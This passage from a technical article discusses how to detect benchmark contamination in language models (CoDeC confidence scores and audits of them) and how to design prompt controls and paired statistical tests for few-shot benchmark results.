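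They measured the separation by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 50%, and CoDeC reached 99.9%. Three older methods, which use the model's probabilities without adding context, reached 75.7%, 78.5% and 89.6%.

However, the seen and unseen datasets were also different kinds of text, which could explain some of the separation. The seen ones were mostly large, varied collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks with a uniform style, where one item helps a model predict the next. But the seen data also included two narrow collections, of music articles and software licences, so variety is less likely to explain all of the separation.

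Fine-tuning avoids the problem because the dataset stays the same. The researchers fine-tuned four models on various datasets, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% each time. They also followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo through its training, and its scores for seen and unseen data had separated after about 2% of the steps.

They then repeated the comparison of dates from *Task Contamination* using confidence. For six models, they scored competition mathematics problems from years before and after the training data ended. As expected, median scores were higher for the earlier years, but the gap of 5 to 15 points was much smaller than the one between seen and unseen datasets in the main test.

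### What else raises the score

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove the benchmark itself was in the training data. When they fine-tuned Pythia on some MMLU questions, its score also became high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on rephrased or shortened questions had a similar effect. They consider this an advantage because such training can also inflate benchmark results, and a search for identical text would miss it.

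Varied datasets can score up to 60% on this test without any contamination, because a random item may be unrelated to the next. The researchers mixed four sources, including GSM8K and a system log. Across the models they tested, each source scored below 20% separately, but the mixture scored 37% to 57%. By contrast, a dataset that repeats one text scores 0% even if the model was trained on it.

Some models also lose confidence for reasons unrelated to memory. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. Its confidence fell even when the preceding text was identical to the item, apparently because it tended to end the text and begin a chat or a chain of reasoning.

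For these reasons, the researchers advise comparing several models on the same dataset, preferably of similar size and including an older one that can't have been trained on it. If all of them score 50%, the dataset is probably just varied. If one scores 85% and the rest 30%, that model needs further investigation.

Their survey of more than 40 models put most scores below 80%. A later version by Zawalski and colleagues (2026) covers more than 60 models and shows why comparison is necessary. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Meta's Llama-4-Scout scored 88% and Llama-4-Maverick 51%. The small Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 68%, although it came out about four months before the benchmark. Scout's 88% still stands out, but a model can evidently score 68% without training on the benchmark. The later version also lowers the limit for "no evidence" from 60% to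 40%.

CoDeC needs the probability of every token in a given text, which rules out many closed models. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that one could estimate the probabilities from repeated answers, though with more noise.

### An independent test

The most thorough outside check is *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), which tested CoDeC and two other detectors on datasets split into a part used for training and a held-out part. A detector had to flag the training part and clear the held-out part. The three detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases overall. CoDeC's separate results add up to 71 correct out of 144, counting inconclusive scores as failures.

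CoDeC usually gave the training and held-out parts of a dataset similar scores. For Pythia-1.4B, it scored the training part of the European Parliament proceedings at 94% and the held-out part at 97%. This is partly to be expected, since the method was not designed to separate the two parts and its developers had already found that scores carry over to similar text. But it means that a high score can't show whether a model saw the test questions or only the training questions, which developers may openly use.

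Missed contamination is a more serious problem. The open OLMo 2 models were trained on GSM8K's training questions, so CoDeC should have given those questions a high score. It gave them 86% for the 1-billion-parameter model, but 56% for the 7-billion one and only 17% for the 13-billion one. For the two larger models, it scored the held-out test questions higher than the training questions.

The original survey contains a similar pattern. Zawalski and colleagues highlight the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which scored 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions. These scores seem to fit how the model was trained, since its developers had deliberately included the training questions and removed questions that overlapped with the test set. But larger versions scored lower on the same training questions. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored about 70%, and the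 72-billion-parameter model scored 45%, which counts as no evidence of contamination under the 2025 thresholds.

The 27% figure is also hard to reconcile with the MMLU experiment, in which training on some questions raised the score for others. Perhaps fine-tuning on a single dataset teaches the dataset's style much more strongly than including it in a large mixture does.

Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models score lower because they rely more on general ability and less on memory. That may be true, but the test could also become less sensitive as models grow. In either case, a low score for a large model doesn't show that the benchmark was missing from its training data.

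Zarzecki and colleagues still found CoDeC scores useful for broad comparisons. Across the OLMo 2 models, text from pretraining scored highest on average, datasets from later training scored lower, and benchmarks used only for evaluation scored lowest. They recommend using CoDeC to find unusual models, not to certify a benchmark result.

### An audit from October 2026

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC to check the datasets for a study of mathematical reasoning. They followed the advice about reference models and chose Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates MATH and GSM8K.

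| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2% | 34.9% | 0% |
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0% |

No score reaches 80%, but all four newer models score well above Pythia on both benchmarks. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that both benchmarks were partly in the models' training data, and that the models could solve much of MATH by recall.

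The comparison is evidence of familiarity, but not of recall. Newer models were probably trained on far more mathematics of every kind than Pythia, and training on similar text raises the score. The study also drew on a pool of 7,043 GSM8K problems, while the official test set has 1,319, so most of the pool must come from the official training set. Training on those problems would not by itself compromise a model's result on the official test.

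Senatorov and colleagues used GSM8K+ to try to rule out other explanations. It keeps the original GSM8K problems but gives each one its own definitions of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which are stated in the prompt. Every model scored 0%, and they concluded that models score higher on GSM8K because they have memorised its exact text.

But the definitions alone could produce the 0%. If every item contains a similarly worded list of definitions, the preceding item makes much of the next one easy to predict, whether or not the model has memorised the problem. The average log-probability rose by 1.1 to 1.4, which triples or quadruples the typical probability of a token. Zawalski and colleagues warned that added labels and instructions lower the score even for training data. A better control would include the definitions but measure confidence only on the words of the original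 problem.

### What confidence shows that accuracy does not

A model's accuracy on a benchmark reflects both its knowledge of the subject and its knowledge of the benchmark. A history student can answer a question about 1789 without having seen the exam, but couldn't predict how the examiner would word it. A model's confidence in the wording of a question depends much more on familiarity with that kind of text than on knowledge of the subject. If adding another item from the same dataset to the prompt lowers this confidence, and does so far more often than in comparable models, the model has probably trained on the dataset or on something very similar.

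A fall in accuracy has more possible causes than a change in confidence. Examples can mislead a model or use up its context, as in the experiments with reasoning models. Rewording the questions is another common check, but it can make them harder for all models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that uncontaminated base models scored about 21 points lower on reworded HellaSwag questions, as large a drop as in deliberately contaminated models. Subtracting the drop in an uncontaminated model removed this false sign of contamination, so tests based on accuracy need a reference model, as tests based on confidence do.

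Probabilities can also reveal contamination that doesn't appear in a model's replies. In *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), small models fine-tuned on GSM8K still wrote varied answers, and a detector that looked for suspiciously similar replies did no better than guessing. Detectors based on token probabilities clearly outperformed it.

A fall in confidence is weaker evidence of how far the benchmark score is inflated. The model may have seen the questions without their answers, as Zawalski and colleagues note, or it may be able to solve them without having memorised the answers. CoDeC's result of 40% in the invented example doesn't mean that the model recalled 40% of the answers, so subtracting it from an accuracy score wouldn't correct for the inflation.

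Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, may also hide the signal. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that trained on benchmark questions before going through reinforcement learning. The difference in log-probability between seen and unseen questions shrank, although the models retained what they had learned from the benchmark. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2026) found that existing detectors were close to random guessing when the benchmark questions entered during reinforcement learning itself. A low contamination score for a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean.

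## Running these prompts as controls in a benchmark

Developers usually present a benchmark score as a measure of knowledge or skill. This can be wrong because of contamination, which CoDeC tries to detect. The score may also reflect how well the model handles the answer format, what the examples give away, or how readily the model copies. A tester can check these explanations by using altered prompts as controls. The same model answers the same questions with one feature of the prompt changed, and the tester compares the result with the normal score.

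### What each prompt controls for

**Format.** A zero-shot prompt and a prompt with trivial examples differ mainly in how clearly they show the form of the answer. If trivial examples raise the score a lot, the model was losing points on format. Counting badly formed replies separately also helps, because an accuracy score alone does not separate format from content. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) describes a test of this kind on models that take audio as input. Shuffling the labels among the example clips left the share of well-formed replies unchanged, but speech recognition became clearly worse, while emotion recognition stayed about the same.

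**Subject cues.** The gap between the scores with normal and out-of-domain examples estimates what the subject matter adds.

**Copying.** Planted answers show how readily a model repeats an answer from its prompt. The right and wrong versions work best together.

Flipped labels contradict the usual meaning of the label words, so they test whether a model follows the examples or its stored associations. They need a task where one rule links every input to its label, such as sentiment classification, so they are of little use on MMLU.

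Prompt length can interfere with any comparison between few-shot and zero-shot prompts. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured how far each model's internal state moved just before the answer. Across 12 models, the random text moved the internal state 11% to 79% as far as real examples did. (Ovcharov's summary gives 40% to 79%, but only three of the models reach 40%.) Ovcharov used this control for internal measurements, but a tester could use the same random text in a benchmark and record the score.

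The table lists the main patterns and the explanations that each one leaves open.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial examples score well above zero-shot | The model was losing points on format | Any added text might have helped |
| Trivial examples score the same as zero-shot | The format was already clear | A gain from format and a loss from distraction cancel out |
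| Out-of-domain examples score the same as normal ones | The subject of the examples adds little | Gains and losses on single questions cancel out |
| Out-of-domain examples score well below normal ones | The examples supply subject cues | Layout, difficulty or length changed as well |
| A planted right answer brings the score near 100% | The model can find and copy an answer | It already knew most of the answers |
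| A planted wrong answer brings the score below guessing | The model follows the prompt over stored knowledge | It had little stored knowledge to override |
| A planted wrong answer changes little | Stored knowledge resists the prompt | The model did not connect the two copies of the question |
| Flipped labels bring a two-way task well below 50% | The model learned the reversed rule | It repeated the most common or most recent label |
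| Flipped labels bring a two-way task to about 50% | The examples and the usual meanings pull about equally | The model was confused and guessed |
| Flipped labels change little | The usual meaning of the labels prevails | The model cannot learn rules from examples |
| Normal examples score below zero-shot | The examples mislead the model | The prompt was too long |

A second control can often rule out the explanation in the last column. For example, if planting a wrong answer has little effect, planting the right one shows whether the model can connect the two copies of the question.

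None of these prompts removes shortcuts in the test questions. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly from single words and word pairs in the questions. On several benchmarks the classifiers did much better than chance, although they had none of the skills being tested. Some language models also did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this inconclusive, and those questions may just be easier.

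Such shortcuts also complicate the out-of-domain control. Examples from another subject may lack a telltale word pattern that same-subject examples share with the test questions. A lower score with out-of-domain examples could then come from losing that shortcut.

### What the controls do to a leaderboard

A control can change every score on a leaderboard without changing the order of the models. Rank agreement is the share of all pairs of models that stay in the same order.

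On the normal five-shot MMLU test, Yi-34B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7b score 76.4%, 62.4% and 45.9%. With a wrong answer planted among five examples, they score 37.4%, 13.2% and 23.6%. Yi-34B stays ahead of both others, but Llama-2-7b overtakes Mistral-7B, so two of the three pairs keep their order and rank agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of swapped pairs from the number of unswapped pairs, then divides by the total, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

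Alzahrani and colleagues define their measure as tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but they report plain tau for these tests. The table gives both versions for their 11 models, which make 55 pairs.

| Examples in the prompt | Compared with | Pairs that swap | Tau, as printed | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, three sets | Zero-shot | 2, 3 and 3 | 0.93, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 |
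| Out-of-domain, two runs | Normal five-shot | 2 and 1 | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| Planted right answer, five examples | Normal five-shot | 17 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Planted wrong answer, five examples | Normal five-shot | 23 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

Trivial examples and out-of-domain ones, such as exam questions from the wrong subject, barely affect the ranking. All 11 swaps in those five runs involve the same three models, Llama-2-13b, its chat version and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which are within 1.6 points of one another on both normal tests.

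Little of the models' original order remains when answers are planted. If the new order were random, rank agreement for 11 models would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The agreement of 0.58 with a planted wrong answer is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and the agreement of 0.69 with a planted right answer is borderline.

Scores with planted answers depend heavily on copying, so this result doesn't make the normal leaderboard unreliable. When the planted answer is right, six of the 11 models score between 97% and 99.8%, so tiny differences decide their order. The result would matter for a leaderboard only if answers to its test questions had leaked into the prompts.

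The mix-up between the two scales also affects how serious other changes look. Alzahrani and colleagues count a shift in the rankings as major when their measure is 0.75 or lower. Shuffling the order of the answer options gave 0.564, which they treat as a major shift. But that value is also plain tau, and rescaled it is 0.78, just above their limit.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that the scores measure what they should, since every model may benefit from the same shortcut. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, gave 12 models only the answer options, and the models often beat guessing. To test whether this ability decided the ranking, they built a set of 820 questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different right answers, so a model that uses only the options can't beat 50%. The models'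 ranking on this set was nearly the same as on the original questions (tau of 0.88 with five examples and 0.91 with ten). The ranking evidently did not depend on the shortcut, although the scores might.

### A control with the wrong baseline

Alzahrani and colleagues gave all five examples the same correct letter to see whether models would pick up the pattern. Most of the drops in score they reported came from comparing results on three hard subjects with results on the whole of MMLU.

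The subjects were college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts, with 100 questions each. The table sets both baselines beside the results.

| Model | Normal, all subjects | Normal, three subjects | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 76.4 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Llama-2-7b | 45.9 | 33.3 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
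| Average of 11 models | 58.8 | 39.0 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 38.4 |

Alzahrani and colleagues report a loss of 26 to 28 points for Yi-34B, but against the right baseline its score changes by at most one point. Averaged over all models and letters, the reported loss is about 21 points. Nearly 20 of those points arise because the three subjects are harder than the rest of MMLU, and only 1.4 come from the letters.

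Part of the effect of the letter A remains. When every example answer is A, ten of the 11 models score lower, and the average drop across all 11 is 3.2 points. Llama-2-7b loses 11.3 points, or 34 questions out of 300, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Its score of 22.0% is close to the 19.7% it would get by always answering A.

The small changes elsewhere don't show that the models ignored the pattern, because this test is a poor way to detect it. D is the right answer to 30% of the questions, so Llama-2-7b would have lost only about three points if it had switched to D on every question. The experimenters could have found out by counting how often each model chose the letter in the examples.

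A companion test comes closer to doing this. Alzahrani and colleagues also moved the correct option of each test question to the same letter as in the examples, so a model that follows the pattern should gain. They again compared the results with scores on the whole of MMLU, this time zero-shot scores. Averaging the results over the four letters roughly cancels any fixed preference for one of them. Compared with the three-subject baseline, this average is higher for Mistral-7B (60%, up from 41%), Llama-2-7b (46%, up from 33%) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (47%, up from 36%). The other six models in the table change by between −7 and +3 points. So some of these models do follow a pattern of letters, but the large losses reported for the first test are not evidence of this.

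### How large a change has to be

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its authors could have asked, and another selection would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the size of this sampling error with every score. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 0.8 points either way on MMLU's 14,042 questions and 5.5 points on 300 questions. A control compares two scores, so the tester needs the margin of error for their difference, which depends on whether the scores are compared question by question.

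| At about 60% accuracy | 14,042 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One score | ±0.8 | ±5.5 |
| Difference between two scores, treated as independent | ±1.1 | ±7.8 |
| Difference on the same questions, if one result in ten changes | ±0.5 | ±3.6 |

Comparing results on the same questions is more precise because the difficulty of the questions affects both scores alike. Only the questions whose result changes carry information about the control. If d is the share of questions that change and g is the gap between the two scores, then:

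standard error of the gap = √((d − g²)/n)

Suppose a model gets 180 of 300 questions right with normal examples. With altered examples, it loses 20 of those and gains 5 others, so its score drops from 60% to 55%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 4.0 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. The paired comparison uses only the 25 questions whose results changed, 20 of which went from right to wrong. If the altered examples made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. This calculation is McNemar's test, and it requires the result for each question as well as the totals.

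In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied paired tests to published leaderboards. An unpaired formula would typically have required 2.15 times as many questions to detect the same gap. Even with paired tests, there were too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the two models in 11 of 40 pairs on an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and in four of the nine neighboring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten. The models in these pairs may still differ in quality.

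Models that write out their answers add a second kind of noise, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. Sida Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

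Symbol scoring on MMLU doesn't have this second kind of noise, because the program reads the letter probabilities directly. Miller suggests using the probability of the correct answer as the score for each question. This would also show drops in confidence that don't change the top letter, like those Kossen and colleagues found with random labels.

The formulas above assume that questions are independent, which is doubtful in a few-shot test because questions often share examples. The same five examples come before all 1,534 of MMLU's professional law questions, so a poor set could lower the scores on all of them at once. Kotawala found that treating the subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups raised the number of unresolved neighbors from four to six. Repeating the test with several sets of examples shows how much the choice of examples matters.

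A small test can still be convincing if the effect is large. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot in 20 trials of placing a picture frame. It succeeded once without a demonstration and 13 times with one. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about twice in 1,000 times, even if the single success without a demonstration came in a trial that the agent failed with a demonstration. On a second task, installing a gear, it succeeded in three of 20 trials both with and without a demonstration.

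By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B's score on news classification fell only from 58.3% to 55.9% with examples, a difference of five questions out of 204, though Ovcharov describes it as the model that examples harm most. Even if those were the only five results that changed, the drop would not be significant at the 5% level. When Ovcharov blocked the model's attention to the examples, it answered seven more questions correctly, which is also weak evidence that the examples had been harming it.

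### Leaks from the examples

The normal few-shot score can be a poor baseline if the prompt contains more information than it appears to, which can happen when the prompt has been tuned. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) points out that researchers often choose a prompt by trying many versions on a large set of labeled questions. A prompt with five examples may therefore have been chosen using hundreds of others.

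Nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, had to complete facts such as a person's birthplace. Each kind of fact had five examples and about 12 possible wordings. One method chose a wording using only the five examples, by hiding each in turn and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four. Wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points lower than those chosen with held-out questions. For the largest GPT-3, the method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

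Some of that gap may be luck. Perez and colleagues appear to have picked the best wording by its score on the same questions used for the comparison, which favors wordings that happened to suit those questions. But tuning is a clear problem for controls. If a tester tunes the normal prompt and then swaps in trivial or out-of-domain examples without retuning, part of the drop in score may come from the lost tuning. The tester should tune every version equally or none of them.

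A test question can also have the same answer as one of its examples. In *CME-SpectrumBench*, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) give models simulated measurements from condensed matter physics and ask for quantities such as an energy level. The benchmark has 190 questions, almost all with three solved examples. In early trials, Wong and colleagues noticed that models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of analysing the new data, so they made sure that no question had the same answer as any of its examples.

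This stops copying from earning full marks, but it doesn't stop the copying. A low score may still mean that a model repeated an example when it could have done the analysis. Near matches can also earn credit, because the benchmark grades answers by their distance from the truth:

score = γ² / ((x − x₀)² + γ²)

Here x is the model's answer, x₀ is the true value and γ is the tolerance, which is 0.003 electronvolts for energies. An answer that is off by γ scores 0.5, and one that is off by 3γ scores 0.1. The best model averaged only 0.34 without tools, so a few near matches could matter. Scoring a program that always repeats an example's answer would show how many points a model could get by copying.

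Answer letters have to recur on a multiple-choice test, but in two MMLU subjects a model could also use their frequencies in the examples to guess test answers. In high-school statistics, the answer is D for four of the five examples and 47% of the test questions. In professional medicine, it is D for four of the five examples and 45% of the test questions. A model that leans towards the most common letter in its examples would score higher in both subjects without knowing any statistics or medicine.

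This leak is negligible across MMLU as a whole. In 26 subjects, at least three of the five examples have the same answer letter, but always choosing that letter would score about 27% there, barely better than guessing. Results for single subjects need more caution than the overall score.

### Controls in benchmarks of 2026

Some recent benchmarks build the controls into their design. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Kun Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take images as well as text on questions such as how many legs an animal has or what shape a traffic sign is. The usual answer is right for 650 of the images. The researchers altered the other 510, for example by giving a peacock three legs, so that stored knowledge points to the wrong answer.

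They kept test images out of the examples and balanced the labels wherever possible. For each number of examples, they drew ten fixed sets of examples and reported the spread. If examples only taught the format, they should help equally on altered and ordinary images. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on the altered images but 2.9 on the ordinary ones.

Scores on the ordinary images were already near the maximum, which weakens the comparison because they had little room to rise. Counting legs gives better evidence, since the model gained 29.4 points on altered images and lost 6.3 on ordinary ones, a drop that a ceiling can't explain. The examples apparently led the model to count what it saw, even where recalling the usual number would have been safer.

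In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) ran each image classification test with normal, shuffled and meaningless labels and recorded the copy rate, the share of answers that match the label of the last example. A high copy rate, together with equal scores for normal and shuffled labels, suggests that the model is repeating the last label and making little use of the images. The copy rate is easy to compute because it doesn't require the correct answers. It needs its own baseline, since even a perfect model would match the last label 25% of the time in a test with four equally common classes.

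In the normal condition, Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% of ordinary photographs correctly with no examples but 43% with one correct example, though it still gave valid labels. A benchmark that reported only the few-shot score would have badly underestimated what this model can recognise.

*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) runs each model on each task twice, once with correct examples and once, as a control, with the answers assigned to the wrong examples. The statistical test compares the two scores within each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't obscure the result.

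Another approach is to make stored knowledge useless. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) criticises MMLU as a test of learning from examples, because a model may fail only for lack of the facts. It instead uses ICLEval, a benchmark of 2,040 items that replaces facts with hash strings, which look like random letters and digits. The model has to copy a string or work out a rule from between 3 and 31 examples. Since no training text could supply the answers, a high score must come from the prompt. However, the score doesn't measure how much the same model relies on the prompt when it could also answer an exam question from memory.

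Benchmark reports are also starting to use paired statistics. *VeriContest* (2026), which tests whether models can write programs along with proofs that they are correct, gives a confidence interval for each score and uses McNemar's test to compare models on its 1,006 problems. It finds no detectable difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing proofs, but warns that this doesn't make them equivalent. Similarly, a control that leaves a score unchanged may still have an effect, since a test with 300 questions could easily miss an effect of three points.
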